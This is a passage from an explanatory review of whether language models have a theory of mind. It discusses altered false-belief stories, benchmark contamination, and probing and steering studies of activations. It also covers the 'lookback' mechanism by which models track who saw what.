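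The original results are less favourable to the models than that. Stating the physical fact that anyone can see inside the container made no difference. Saying that the character looked at it helped a little, and only saying that she recognised the contents brought GPT-4 close to its usual score. Inferring that someone who looks at popcorn in plain view will know it is popcorn takes more than knowledge about plastic, and Pi and colleagues call such inferences "arguably crucial parts of a Theory of Mind". In the list above, the difficulty is mainly at step 3 and in connecting it with step 4, where knowledge of the world must be combined with the Perception principle.

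The experiment is evidence against the idea that GPT-4 had only memorised a script. The version in which the character recognises the contents is no closer to Kosinski's original than the other altered versions are, and a script about misleading labels would still have produced the food on the label. GPT-4 named the contents instead. It had difficulty working out what the character knew, but once the story made this clear, it could combine her knowledge with her delight to infer what she liked. (A model that fails with the nurse whose meeting changed rooms may have the same difficulty.) However, the added sentence nearly states the character's belief, so GPT-4's success shows only that it could make the final inference about what she liked. GPT-3.5 was barely better than chance even with this help.

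Missing knowledge of the physical world cannot explain all of Ullman's results, because only three of his eight changes depend on what a character can see. When Sam's friend tells her about the popcorn, the story states that she believes it. When Sam fills the bag herself, by Persistence she only has to go on believing what she already knows. Mark should know where he put the cat. GPT-3.5 failed on these stories too, and they are stronger evidence against a belief principle than the transparent bag is. Pi and colleagues did not test these stories.

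The wording might explain some of these failures. Hu and colleagues observe that readers expect a writer to mention things for a reason. If a story added that Sam could neither smell nor taste what was in the bag, a reader might take this as a hint that she would have to rely on the label. Ullman's stories contain similar hints. The one with the phone call still ends with the statement that John doesn't know what happened while he was away, although Mark has told him what was going to happen. A careful reader can reconcile the two, but might also suspect that the writer didn't intend the call to change what John believes.

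### How people do

Ullman assumed that anyone with a theory of mind could handle his changes. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024) tested this by giving 757 people stories with these kinds of changes. The participants failed on half of them, and Hu and colleagues noted that the GPT models did even worse.

The same researchers had also tested people on ordinary false-belief stories. Of 51 people who read newly written versions, only five made any mistakes, typically by giving an answer too vague to score. So the alterations made the task harder for people as well. Strachan and colleagues could not tell whether their participants stuck to a familiar script or overlooked physical details such as the transparency of a container, and either could also explain the models' errors.

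This rules out the simplest form of Ullman's argument, that a single wrong answer shows there is no theory. The models' larger number of errors is still evidence, but it might mean that they apply a theory less reliably than people do, apply one to fewer kinds of story, or have none.

### Stories that models may have seen

Conversely, a model could answer altered stories correctly for the wrong reasons. Ullman predicted that later models might well pass his tests, and acknowledged in a footnote that publishing them probably made future researchers' work harder. He chose not to provide a way to generate more variations, because developers could train on them. A model might then learn to handle the range of likely examples without learning what they have in common.

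Hu and colleagues distinguish two ways this can happen. A new model's training text may include published test items, which makes progress from one model to the next look greater than it is. Developers may also update a commercial model on questions it got wrong. Writing new stories is not enough to prevent this, because any story researchers submit to such a model may become training material. Hu and colleagues therefore recommend testing models that anyone can download, which stay the same once released.

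*Do large language models have a theory of mind?* (Pang, Pang and colleagues, 2025), a published letter about Kosinski's study, argues that a model trained on false-belief tasks should make a recognisable kind of error. It should attribute false beliefs to characters who have none, as when a story has the usual form but the container is transparent. Shapira and colleagues found errors that fit this prediction, but a model that had never trained on such tasks could make the same errors if it failed to infer that the character could see the contents. The errors are therefore less distinctive of such training than the letter suggests.

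A more direct test is to compare a famous story with a new one of the same length. Getachew and Saparov (2025), in *Language Models Might Not Understand You*, did this with StorySim, a program that lets researchers specify the characters, a map of rooms and a few key events, then fills in the rest of the story at random. On a well-known moved-object story with five events, GPT-4 and DeepSeek's R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, were right every time. When asked where one character thought another was in random five-event stories, GPT-4 scored 75% and R1 87%. Familiarity is a likely reason for the difference, although tracking people who move between rooms may be harder than tracking one object.

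### Following people and following their beliefs

StorySim can also separate mistakes about what happened from mistakes about what someone believes. Suppose Bob and Charlie are in a room with Alice when she leaves for room 3. Later, Charlie and Alice meet again without Bob, and she goes somewhere else. Getachew and Saparov ask where Bob thinks Charlie thinks Alice is. The answer is room 3, because Bob doesn't know about the later meeting. They also ask a question that doesn't involve beliefs: where did Alice go after she was in the same room as Bob and Charlie? The answer is again room 3.

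In 2026 they asked four models or families of models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4, both questions about a hundred stories of a hundred events each. Every model did far better on the event question. GPT-5.4 scored only nine percentage points higher than GPT-4 on the belief question, despite the years between them. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 models never answered the belief question correctly when they got the matching event question wrong. We would expect this if a model has to follow the events before it can work out who believes what.

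Models often answered correctly about where Alice had gone but wrongly about Bob, so failure to keep track of the story cannot explain all the errors. But the question about events specifies which moment to look for, when all three were together, while the question about beliefs requires the model to find that moment by working out what each person has seen. That work involves applying the Ignorance principle, which belongs in a test of mindreading, but it also involves a long search through a hundred events. A fairer comparison might ask about the last time Bob and Charlie were both with Alice, which would require the search but not reasoning about beliefs.

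For comparison, Getachew and Saparov gave twelve students fifty StorySim stories each, and the students averaged 96%. The stories had the same setting, but the questions may not have been about what one person thinks another thinks, so the students' average is not directly comparable to GPT-5.4's scores. These results also do not show how GPT-5.4 would answer about a transparent bag, because StorySim's stories are new rather than altered versions of familiar ones.

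Recent models do better on other tasks. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5 adapted better than people did to increasingly sophisticated opponents at rock-paper-scissors. But a player can do that by predicting moves well, without using the same principles that would explain what Sam believes about her bag.

### Two answers about the same bag

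Ullman did not make much of an inconsistency in GPT-3.5's answers about the transparent bag. The model gave 95% to the continuation that Sam believes the bag is full of chocolate. But when the story said that she was delighted with the bag, the model favoured the continuation that she loves eating popcorn, by 58% to 36%. The second answer is right, and taken alone it would count as a success.

GPT-3.5's two answers are inconsistent, because if Sam thinks she has found chocolate and is delighted, she loves chocolate. A predictor that used one record of her belief for both questions would have got both right or both wrong. A person who overlooked the word "transparent", for example, would get both wrong. The inconsistency suggests that whatever produced the first answer had little influence on the second. The story about Mark's cat shows a milder inconsistency. The model gave a 99% probability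 to Mark *thinking* that the cat was in the basket, but only 54% to his *looking* for it there. In an earlier draft, Ullman had reported the model answering that the delighted Sam loved chocolate. He later found that an extra space he had typed before one of the sentences had changed the answer.

These results come from single stories given to one old model, and some of the probabilities are close to even. Still, disagreement between answers is better evidence against a shared record of belief than a wrong answer is, because it doesn't depend on whether the model understood transparent plastic. Researchers using altered stories as evidence could therefore ask several questions about each one, such as what Sam can see, what she believes, what she will tell a friend and what would surprise her. If a model's answers are that she can see the popcorn but believes the bag is full of chocolate,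 the error is in the step from seeing to believing. If its answer is that she sees only the label, and its other answers follow from that, it may be applying a sound principle to a scene it has misread.

Consistent answers would not settle the matter either, and Ullman thinks the same of success in general. He thinks researchers could keep trusting false-belief tasks as tests of children while doubting a model that passes every variation, because children learn from far less text and probably work differently inside. This reply avoids Kosinski's dilemma, but it also means that no answers, however robust, could convince him without evidence about the process that produced them. That evidence has to come from the model's activations, which may represent Sam's belief consistently even when the model's answers vary, or may be as inconsistent as the answers.

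## A representation of belief that carries over between tasks

Noor, a barista, wants to make a cappuccino for a customer who asked for oat milk, so she fills a pitcher with it. A coworker then swaps the oat milk for almond milk. In one version Noor sees the swap, and in another she does not. In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) used stories like this to look for a record of the character's belief inside two language models. They then changed the models' activations to see whether the answers would change too. Later work often cites the study as early evidence that language models represent belief abstractly.

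The two models, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B, are small and old, with about seven billion weights each. They also did poorly on the task. Mistral-7B correctly answered 95% of questions about the character's belief when the character had seen the change, but only 33% when the character had missed it, well below the 50% expected from guessing. GPT-4 answered 98% of the same false-belief questions correctly.

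### One statement, two labels

The stories come from BigToM, a test that Kanishk Gandhi and colleagues introduced in *Understanding Social Reasoning in Language Models with Language Models* (2023). They generated the stories automatically from causal templates, which let them control which facts they stated and which they left the reader to infer. In each story, a character wants something and forms a belief about the situation, an event changes the situation, and in the last sentence the character either notices the change or doesn't. The subjects vary a good deal. In one story a monkey eats the mangoes a farmer means to pick, and in another an octopus opens a pearl diver's oyster.

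Zhu and colleagues followed each story with a statement and labelled the statement twice, once from the character's point of view and once from that of an observer who knows everything in the story.

| | "The pitcher contains almond milk" | "The pitcher contains oat milk" |
|---|---|---|
| Noor sees the swap | observer: true; Noor: true | observer: false; Noor: false |
| Noor does not see it | observer: true; Noor: false | observer: false; Noor: true |

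They gave the model the story and the statement, without a question, and recorded activations at the last word. They took these from the model's *attention heads*, components that carry information from earlier words to later ones. Each layer has many heads, and Zhu and colleagues trained separate probes for each one. A probe computes a weighted sum of the head's activations, as described earlier, and converts this score into a probability that the statement is true from the chosen point of view:

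probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

A score of 0 gives 50%, a score of 2 gives 88% and a score of −2 gives 12%.

Probes could predict the observer's label from many of Mistral's heads, and the best head averaged 97.8% accuracy. For Noor's label, most heads were no better than guessing, but a small group in the middle layers exceeded 80% on stories the probes had not trained on. When Zhu and colleagues repeated the procedure with 100 different splits of the stories, the best head for the character's belief averaged 78.3%. This lower figure is safer because the highest score among hundreds of heads is usually partly due to luck.

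The observer's label records only what is true in the story, so predicting it from activations does not show that the model has its own belief about the milk. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview, assumes such a belief when it takes these results to mean that the models can appreciate that the character's belief differs from their own.

### What a score of 78% could mean

Zhu and colleagues tested whether the best heads beat 75%, not just 50%. The table suggests why this is a useful threshold. Suppose a head records only whether Noor saw the swap and whether the statement is true. Together these two facts determine whether Noor believes the statement, but a linear probe cannot combine them correctly. Let s be 1 if she saw the swap and 0 if she did not, and let t be 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. The probe's score is then

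score = as + bt + c

For the probe to be right every time, the score must be positive when s and t are both 1 and when both are 0, so the sum of those two scores, a + b + 2c, must be positive. The score must be negative in the other two cases, but those scores have the same sum, which would then have to be negative. The sum cannot be both positive and negative, so the probe can get at most three of the four cases right, or 75%.

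A linear probe that reliably does better than the two separate facts would allow suggests that the head holds something closer to Noor's belief itself, with the two facts already combined. The best head only just passes this test. But its accuracy was about equal when the character saw the change (80.7%) and when the character missed it (76.2%), whereas a probe that made the best use of the two separate facts would be right every time in one version and half the time in the other.

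Zhu and colleagues also tried a more flexible probe, a small neural network, which was more accurate overall. That result is harder to interpret, because such a probe can work out a belief by combining the two facts itself, even if the model does not. *OmniToM* (2026), a benchmark that examines the beliefs behind models' answers, notes that models may identify who perceived what and still struggle to infer what those people believe.

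Even a perfect linear probe would not establish what the head represents. In BigToM, a character has a false belief because they missed a change, and the story usually makes this explicit with a sentence such as "Noor does not see her coworker swapping the milk". A head could encode only that the last sentence contains "not" and that the statement describes the earlier situation. The probe could then recover the right label even if the head did not represent Noor's belief.

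### Changing the activations

A probe can also find information that the model does not use in its answer, as it might if it read the first letter of Noor's name. To find out whether the models used what the probes had read, Zhu and colleagues *steered* them, which means adding a fixed set of numbers to the activations while the model writes its answer. They chose the heads with the most accurate probes, sixteen of them in Mistral, and changed each one as follows:

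new activations = old activations + α × σ × θ

Here θ is a direction, a list of numbers taken from a probe's weights that specifies how much to raise or lower each activation relative to the others. The number σ measures how much the head's activations normally vary along that direction, and α sets how strongly to shift them along it.

The natural choice for θ is the direction in which the probe for Noor's label gives a higher probability that she believes the statement. Steering Mistral in that direction lowered its accuracy on false beliefs from 33% to 30%, while a random direction left it at 33%. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the much stronger record of the facts overpowered the record of the character's belief. Another possibility is that Mistral does not use the information this probe detects. Steering against the observer's record raised false-belief accuracy to 49%.

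The direction that worked best came from a third probe, which sorted each statement into one of the four combinations of labels. Zhu and colleagues used the probe's direction for statements that are true for the character and false for the observer (the bottom right cell of the table). Steering Mistral in this direction raised its false-belief accuracy from 33% to 66% and lowered its true-belief accuracy from 95% to 85%. Steering did not disrupt the model in general, as its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, was 57.5% before steering and 57.7% after.

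### From one question to another

BigToM has three kinds of question. In *Forward Belief* questions, the kind discussed so far, the model is told whether Noor saw the swap and has to infer what she believes. In *Forward Action* questions, it is told the same thing but has to predict what she will do, such as using the milk in the pitcher or fetching some more. In *Backward Belief* questions, it is told what she does next but not whether she saw the swap, and has to infer what she believes.

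Zhu and colleagues found the direction using the Forward Belief task, then steered the models along that direction on the other two tasks. The table gives accuracy before and after steering. "Both" is the share of scenarios in which the model answered both the true-belief and false-belief versions correctly.

| Model and task | True belief | False belief | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, Forward Belief | 0.95 → 0.85 | 0.33 → 0.66 | 0.31 → 0.58 |
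| Mistral, Forward Action | 0.92 → 0.90 | 0.30 → 0.40 | 0.26 → 0.33 |
| Mistral, Backward Belief | 0.91 → 0.73 | 0.22 → 0.38 | 0.16 → 0.22 |
| DeepSeek, Forward Belief | 0.73 → 0.63 | 0.47 → 0.74 | 0.37 → 0.38 |
| DeepSeek, Forward Action | 0.77 → 0.75 | 0.48 → 0.57 | 0.31 → 0.37 |
| DeepSeek, Backward Belief | 0.64 → 0.57 | 0.50 → 0.57 | 0.29 → 0.28 |

The intervention transferred between tasks. On Forward Action, a direction found on another task raised Mistral's false-belief accuracy to 40%, compared with 41% for a direction found on Forward Action itself. On Backward Belief, the corresponding figures were 38% and 44%. A random direction never raised false-belief accuracy on these two tasks by more than one percentage point. If the model used one record of Noor's belief both to predict her actions and to explain them, changing that record should affect all three kinds of answer, and this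 is roughly what happened. Even a stronger model may not have such a record. Without steering, GPT-4 answered 98% of the false-belief questions correctly on Forward Belief and 81% on Forward Action, but only 53% on Backward Belief.

However, accuracy on true beliefs sometimes fell as accuracy on false beliefs rose. On Backward Belief, Mistral gained 16 percentage points on false beliefs and lost 18 on true ones, so its average accuracy fell slightly. DeepSeek gained 7 and lost 7. Even on Forward Belief, DeepSeek improved by 27 points on false beliefs, but the number of scenarios it got right in both the true-belief and false-belief versions barely increased.

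### What steering changed in the answers

Steering adds the same numbers whether or not Noor saw the swap, so it gives the model no new information about her. It can still improve the score by correcting a general tendency to name the true situation. A rough calculation for Mistral on Forward Belief treats every wrong answer as a choice of the other option. When the character missed the change, steering raised the log odds of an answer that ignores the change from −0.7 to +0.7. When the character saw it, steering raised them from −2.9 to −1.7. Mistral's answers already depended on whether the character had noticed the change before steering was applied, and steering moved them towards the earlier situation by about the same amount in both cases (1.4 and 1.2).

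The individual answers that Zhu and colleagues list also suggest that the direction may represent something like "how things were at first" instead of what a character believes now. In one story, a bonsai grower called Hiro sees the wind snap off some overgrown branches. The steered model answered that he believes the tree has overgrown branches, and added "(initially)". Steering caused ten of Mistral's hundred true-belief answers to be scored as wrong. In seven of them, the model chose what the character had believed at first, and in the other three it gave the right letter followed by irrelevant text. A representation of how things were at first would explain the transfer between tasks as well as a representation of belief would, because on all three tasks the right answer about a false belief describes how things were before the change.

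Steering corrected 33 of Mistral's false-belief answers, but in 13 of these it corrected only the letter of the chosen option, because the original answer had already described the character's belief correctly. For example, when a fox had stolen a farmer's eggs without his noticing, the unsteered model chose the letter for "the fox has stolen the eggs" but then wrote that the farmer believes the nest contains eggs.

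The option letters are a more serious problem in DeepSeek's answers. Of the 59 answers that changed between right and wrong, 56 switched from option (b) to option (a). A preference for (a) is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because 48 of the 59 new answers also described what the character had believed at first. But the experiment does not separate a preference for (a) from a shift toward the character's first belief. Researchers could separate them by asking each question twice, with the options reversed the second time.

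### A second set of stories

Transfer between tasks does not establish transfer between kinds of story. A direction might affect predictions, explanations and reports of belief in every BigToM story because these stories all follow the same template. Theory-theory predicts that models also use the same representation in stories where people come to have false beliefs in other ways.

Zhu and colleagues took a step in this direction in an appendix, using ToMi, a set of stories about moved objects told in short, plain sentences. In one story, Evelyn and Owen are in a cellar, where a belt is in a bathtub. Evelyn leaves, and Owen moves the belt to an envelope. The story leaves out the fact that Evelyn missed the move, so the model has to infer it from her absence. This removes the easy clue in BigToM's last sentence.

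When they trained new probes on these stories, the most informative heads tended to be the same ones as for BigToM. Across Mistral's heads, the correlation between the two sets of accuracies was 0.86. The probe directions for the two datasets were moderately similar, though less similar than those for the three BigToM tasks were to each other. More importantly, steering Mistral on ToMi with the direction found in BigToM raised its false-belief accuracy from 63.8% to 71.0%, while steering with a random direction gave 63.3%. The BigToM direction also raised accuracy over all the ToMi questions from 66.0% to 67.9%.

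This is better evidence than the main experiment that the representation is abstract, because the wording is different and so is the way the reader learns of the character's ignorance. However, the effect is small, and in both ToMi and BigToM characters hold false beliefs because they missed a change. A direction that represents "how things were at first", rather than belief, would therefore help with both.

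A story about a lie could distinguish the two interpretations. Suppose the coworker never touches the pitcher but tells Noor that the oat milk has been replaced with almond milk, and Noor believes her. Noor's false belief now comes after her true one. A direction that represents her current belief should move the answer towards almond milk, while a direction that represents the earlier situation should move it towards oat milk.

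### Model size, further training and irrelevant words

In *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*, Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) extended the probing to twelve models from two families, Pythia and Llama 2, with 70 million to 70 billion weights. They again used BigToM, but trained their probes on the combined activations that each layer passes to the next instead of on the activations of separate heads.

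Probes predicted the observer's label with 95% accuracy even from the smallest model's activations. Accuracy on the character's label varied far more between models. The best probe reached about 80% in the 13-billion-weight Llama 2 model but only about 60% in a Pythia model of nearly the same size. Bortoletto and colleagues attribute the gap to training, because Llama 2 was trained on nearly seven times as much text. Pythia's low accuracy also fits Rivière and colleagues' finding that Pythia models of every size stayed at chance on the stories about David's wine.

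Further training on example answers, with or without people's ratings, raised probe accuracy by up to 29 percentage points in the smaller models but barely changed it in the largest. Trott and colleagues had found that such training had no reliable effect on the accuracy of models' answers about the wine. The two results are compatible because a model's activations may contain more information about a character's belief than its answers show.

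To check that the probes had not memorised the training stories, Bortoletto and colleagues trained new probes on randomly shuffled labels, and these performed at chance. As a second check, they reduced the activations to a few summary values, which gave the probes far fewer weights to adjust, and the probes kept most of their accuracy. The researchers conclude that the models' representations of belief are structured and not the product of spurious correlations.

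The checks show only that the probes detect something systematic about the stories, which need not be belief. Shuffling the labels breaks their connection to everything in the stories, including misleading clues. A probe that relied on the word "not" and on which situation came first would therefore also fail on shuffled labels.

Bortoletto and colleagues also varied the text that the models read. Accuracy for the character's belief generally fell when they put ten random words or pieces of words before the statement. It also fell when they added an irrelevant statement from another story and, unexpectedly, when they specified that the statement referred to the end of the story. Accuracy for the observer's label was much less affected, and was about 95% even with the irrelevant statement. Accuracy for the character's belief improved when they stated the character's initial belief in the story,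 which should hardly be necessary when Noor has just filled the pitcher herself. A record of belief that depends on such details would be poorly suited to a theory, whose principles give the same answer whatever random words surround the statement.

### Steering that improves both kinds of answer

Bortoletto and colleagues also steered the models, using a method that does not require a probe. They ran each story with a "positive" and a "negative" answer, recorded the activations for both, and averaged the differences:

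direction = average of (activations with positive answer − activations with negative answer)

They then added this direction, multiplied by a chosen strength, while the model processed its answer. As in the earlier study, they found the direction using Forward Belief and tested it on all three tasks.

The effects were much larger. On Backward Belief, the accuracy of the original Llama 2 model with 70 billion weights rose from 73% to 94% on true beliefs and from 53% to 92% on false ones. The share of scenarios it got right in both versions rose from 32% to 83%. Zhu and colleagues' steering method raised that share only to 37%.

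A constant push towards the earlier situation could not produce these gains, because it would lower accuracy on true beliefs. The direction must interact with the rest of the computation in a way that varies with the story. The gains are therefore stronger evidence than the Mistral results that the models had relevant information they were not fully using. But the improvement on both kinds of question also suggests that the positive answers were simply the correct ones. If so, the direction might represent "this answer fits the story" rather than anything specific to belief.

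A control experiment adds to this doubt. Bortoletto and colleagues replaced the event that changes the situation with an irrelevant one, such as a musician starting to play while Noor makes the coffee. Steering still improved the models' answers, and the researchers take this to show that it does no harm. But if a direction also helps when nobody has missed a relevant change, its effects are not limited to the difference between a character's belief and the facts. Asking the steered models questions about the same stories that do not concern beliefs, such as what the pitcher really contains, would show how general the effect is.

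### Whether the answers have a common cause

By the Evans-Davies criterion, a shared state should cause the various answers that depend on a belief. Zhu and colleagues come closer to showing this than any test of answers alone could, because changing one set of heads in one direction affected answers about beliefs, actions and the reasons for actions, and to some extent answers about a second set of stories. Mistral is therefore unlikely to handle each of these questions entirely separately. Bortoletto and colleagues found similar transfer between tasks in larger models, but only on BigToM, so their results add no evidence about different kinds of story.

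However, the common cause may not be a record of belief. None of the three BigToM tasks includes a question about what is really in the pitcher, so the results do not show whether steering changes the model's answers about Noor without changing its answers about the milk. Zhu and colleagues also used the same direction for stories about mangoes, oysters and kilns, so it cannot be the part of the model that records what a particular character believes. At best, it affects how much weight the model gives to a character's point of view relative to the facts. A theory of mind would need this kind of weighting, but also separate records of what each character believes, which a researcher could change one at a time.

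## How a model keeps track of who saw what

*Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traces how a language model gets from a short story to an answer about what a character believes. In a story of the kind it uses, Bob and Carla are working in a busy restaurant. Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. If the model is asked what Carla believes the cup contains, the expected answer is "coffee", since she filled it. For the bottle, the expected answer is "unknown", because there is nothing in the story about her seeing Bob fill it. Zhu and colleagues had steered their models with one direction for every character in every story, whereas Prakash and colleagues looked for the records that tie a particular drink to a particular person.

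The stories come from CausalToM, a set written for the study using 103 names, 21 containers and 23 contents. BigToM was too intricate for most of the experiments, because changing one detail can make the rest of a story senseless. For example, if opening a gate causes a flood, a version in which the gate stays shut cannot then describe the flood.

They studied three downloadable models from 2024, Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. These answered correctly 88% to 97% of the time, depending on the model and the kind of story. Many smaller models did badly. A version of OLMo 2 13B was the most accurate model on the stories about David's wine, but here it scored 52% when the story didn't mention who could see whom and 36% when it did.

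### Order labels and two lookbacks

According to Prakash and colleagues, the model first gives each character, container and drink an *order label*, which records whether it is the first or second of its kind in the story. Bob, the bottle and beer are each labeled first, and Carla, the cup and coffee are each labeled second. The labels do not depend on the words, so Carla would be the first character in a story that began with her.

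The model then binds the labels into triples. At the word "coffee", its activations include coffee's own label (second drink) and the labels of the matching character and container (second character, second container). The activations at "beer" include the three "first" labels.

When the question asks what Carla believes the cup contains, the model copies her label and the cup's label to the end of the prompt, where it will produce the answer. It then needs two retrievals, which Prakash and colleagues call lookbacks:

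1. The *binding lookback* finds the drink whose activations include the same pair of labels, and brings back that drink's label, "second drink".
2. The *answer lookback* uses "second drink" to find the word with that label, and brings back "coffee".

A lookback works rather like a cloakroom. The attendant tears a numbered ticket in two, pins one half to the coat and gives the other to the owner, who later exchanges it for the coat. The half on the coat corresponds to what Prakash and colleagues call the *address*, the owner's half to the *pointer* and the coat to the *payload*.

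Attention heads do the matching. A head computes one list of numbers, q, from the activations at the end of the prompt and another list, k, from those at each earlier word. To compare q with the list for word s, it multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the products, which gives q·kₛ. If each list has d entries, then

attention to word s = e^(q·kₛ/√d) ÷ (the sum of the same quantity over all the words)

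If q·k/√d is 5 for "coffee" and 0 for "beer", and we ignore the other words, the head gives "coffee" 99.3% of its attention (e⁵ ÷ (e⁵ + 1)) and copies information almost entirely from there.

A model reads the story before it reaches the question. Prakash and colleagues suggest that it is therefore useful to leave labelled information where it occurs and retrieve it when needed, instead of answering every possible question in advance.

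### An answer that belongs to neither story

To test this account, Prakash and colleagues copied activations from one story into another, a method called an *interchange intervention*. In each experiment, they used 80 pairs of stories that the model had answered correctly and repeated the copying at every layer. They counted how often the model's answer changed as their account predicted.

One pair shows how this works. In the original story, Carla comes second and fills the cup with coffee. In the other, she comes first and fills it with tea. The question in both is what she believes the cup contains. The researchers copied the activations at the very end of the prompt from the tea story into the coffee story. The result should depend on what those activations carry:

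| If the copied activations carry | The model should answer |
|---|---|
| the word "tea" | tea |
| the names "Carla" and "cup" | coffee |
| the label "first drink" | beer |

When the researchers copied activations from any layer between 34 and 52 of Llama-3-70B, which has 80 layers, the model consistently answered "beer". When they copied them from layers after 56, it answered "tea" in all 80 cases. So the activations carry the label of the right drink first and the word itself only in later layers, as the two lookbacks would require.

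The answer "beer" is strong evidence because it is not the right answer to either story. If the copied activations had carried the finished answer, the model would have output "tea", and if they had carried nothing relevant, it would still have output "coffee". Damage to the computation might have caused errors, but there is no reason those errors would so regularly be the first drink in the original story. With only two drinks, another possible explanation is that the swap makes the model output the other one. That is less plausible in stories with three characters, containers and drinks, where there are two other drinks. Prakash and colleagues found the same two lookbacks in Qwen2.5-14B on such stories.

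In a second experiment, they swapped the story's two sentences without changing the words. They then copied the activations at "beer" and "coffee" in the reversed story to the same words in the original. The copied activations carried the opposite order labels. The model now answered "beer" when asked about Carla's cup. The effect was strongest at layers 33 to 38, where the drink words appear to carry the labels of their characters and containers.

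A third experiment changed the labels at the characters and containers themselves. On its own this did nothing, as the account predicts, because both halves of each ticket come from there, and they still match if both change. When the researchers also held the activations at the drinks fixed, so that only one half changed, the model retrieved the wrong drink. The steps appeared at these layers in Llama-3-70B:

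| Layers | What the activations carry | Where in the text |
|---|---|---|
| 20–34 | order labels of characters and containers | their words in the story |
| 33–38 | these labels, with the label of the drink they belong to | each drink |
| by 34 | labels of the character and container in the question | end of the prompt |
| 34–52 | label of the right drink | end of the prompt |
| after 56 | the right drink | end of the prompt |

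The answer lookback therefore takes place between layers 52 and 56. The swaps had similar effects in the other two models.

### When Bob can see Carla

Some CausalToM stories end with two more sentences, which state that Bob can observe Carla's actions and that Carla cannot observe Bob's. The correct answer for what Bob believes is in the cup is now "coffee", although he never touched the cup. The model cannot get this answer from the triples alone, because the labels at "coffee" are Carla's.

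Prakash and colleagues propose a third retrieval, the *visibility lookback*. When the model processes the sentence about what Bob can see, it forms a label for the relation between him and Carla. One copy of the label stays at that sentence, and another goes to the words that follow, including the question. The model matches the copies to bring information from the sentence into the question, and its representation of Bob's beliefs comes to include what Carla did.

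To test this, they took a story in which one character cannot observe the other and copied in activations from a story in which that character can. The answer should then change from "unknown" to a drink. Copying at the visibility sentence worked between layers 10 and 23, and copying at the question and answer worked after layer 31. Neither worked alone from layer 24 to layer 31, but copying at both places worked at every layer from 10 onwards. The failure of either one alone would be expected if the model compares two copies of a label at layers 24 to 31, since replacing only one copy would create a mismatch.

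It is less certain what this lookback retrieves. Prakash and colleagues blocked attention from the second visibility sentence to earlier parts of the story, which reduced the effect of their swaps. They speculate that the payload is the order label of the character Bob observes, which would let the model find Carla's drink. Because their stories have only two characters, they could not distinguish this from other possibilities.

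### Noor's milk and a thrilling plot

CausalToM has no false beliefs, the central feature of Maxi's story. Nobody changes the contents of a container after it is filled, so characters may not know what is inside, but they never hold a mistaken belief about it. BigToM does include false beliefs, and Prakash and colleagues used it for what they call a preliminary check on Llama-3-70B.

When Noor has seen the milk swapped, the right answer is almond, the second of the two kinds in her story. The researchers replaced activations at the end of this prompt with those from an unrelated story, where the right answer was the first of two possibilities, "thrilling plot". This changed the model's answer to "oat milk", the first kind in Noor's story, when done at layers 33 to 51, and to "thrilling plot" when done after layer 59. The visibility swaps also had effects like those in CausalToM, at somewhat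 different layers.

The intervention thus worked across BigToM stories on unrelated subjects. But a false belief in BigToM always matches the first state of affairs, so the swap could have transferred the label "first" rather than anything about belief. Such a label might also explain why Zhu and colleagues' steering direction seemed to represent how things were at first.

Prakash and colleagues found that the model represents the labels along quite different directions in CausalToM and BigToM. The procedure looks the same in both, but it uses different states. This difference is weaker evidence for a single theory, by the Evans-Davies criterion, than a shared state would be. The same weights might still do the matching in both, or the model might have learned similar procedures separately.

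### A procedure that leads from seeing to believing

For a theory-theorist, the most encouraging feature of the mechanism is that it combines separate labels for characters and containers, which can apply to any name or container. A model with a separate rule for each question would not need such labels. In one experiment, Prakash and colleagues changed only a character's order label, keeping the container's label fixed, and the answer changed from "unknown" to a drink. The separate labels resemble the separate states that Evans's speaker has for names and predicates. The mechanism is also more specific than anything Zhu and colleagues found, because the labels determine whose drink the model retrieves.

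The visibility lookback connects what Bob sees with what he believes, which a list of who did what would not do by itself. Changing whether Bob sees Carla changes the model's answer in the right direction.

However, the prompt specifies how seeing and believing are related. Each story is preceded by six instructions, including a rule that a character forms a belief only by acting or by observing an action. Another instruction is to answer "unknown" if the character has no belief about the container. A model could follow these instructions as arbitrary rules. To test this, researchers could reverse the rule about observation, so that characters believe only what they have *not* observed. If the same lookbacks then produced the reversed answers equally well, the connection between seeing and believing would come from the prompt, and the model would supply only the means of applying it.

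The instructions cannot be the whole explanation, because models also make the connection without them. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, gave models sentences to complete, with no instructions. For example, Anna paints a cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees Anna but not Ben. The model then has to fill in what colour Carol thinks the cup is. Changing which painter Carol sees changed the answer in 99% of cases for a seven-billion-weight Qwen model, and in similar proportions for two other models. When the text stated what someone believed, a sentence about what that person could see almost never changed the answer. Steele and colleagues conclude that a model uses a lookback only when it must derive a belief. However, they showed the dependence on sight by changing the text, and did not locate the step inside the model.

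### Bookkeeping without minds

Much of the mechanism also appears in tasks that do not involve beliefs. *The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (Zhou, 2026) used lists of plain facts, such as "Petra eats the buckwheat. Freya eats the amaranth." It measured the average change in a model's activations, over many lists, when the question switches from the first fact to the second. Adding this average change to the model's activations during a question about Petra in a new list should make the model name Freya's food.

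In lists of four facts, adding such a change made a Qwen model choose the intended fact in 84% of cases, Google's Gemma in 54% and a small Llama model in 36%. Random changes of the same size almost never did. Zhou also copied all the activations at the end of one prompt into a second prompt that asked about a different position in its own list. The models often answered with the fact from the second prompt's list at the position the first prompt had asked about, and Qwen did so in 81% of cases. The answer "beer" follows the same pattern, which here arises from sentences about who eats what, so the beer result is good evidence for order labels but not for a process devoted to belief.

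Zhou's results also suggest that the labels may indicate which fact a character belongs to, rather than the order in which the characters are named. In "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear", Carol is the third name but belongs to the second fact. The activations matched the pattern for the second fact in at least 96% of cases in each of the three models. In CausalToM, the second character always belongs to the second story sentence, so the "second character" label might mean "character in the second fact".

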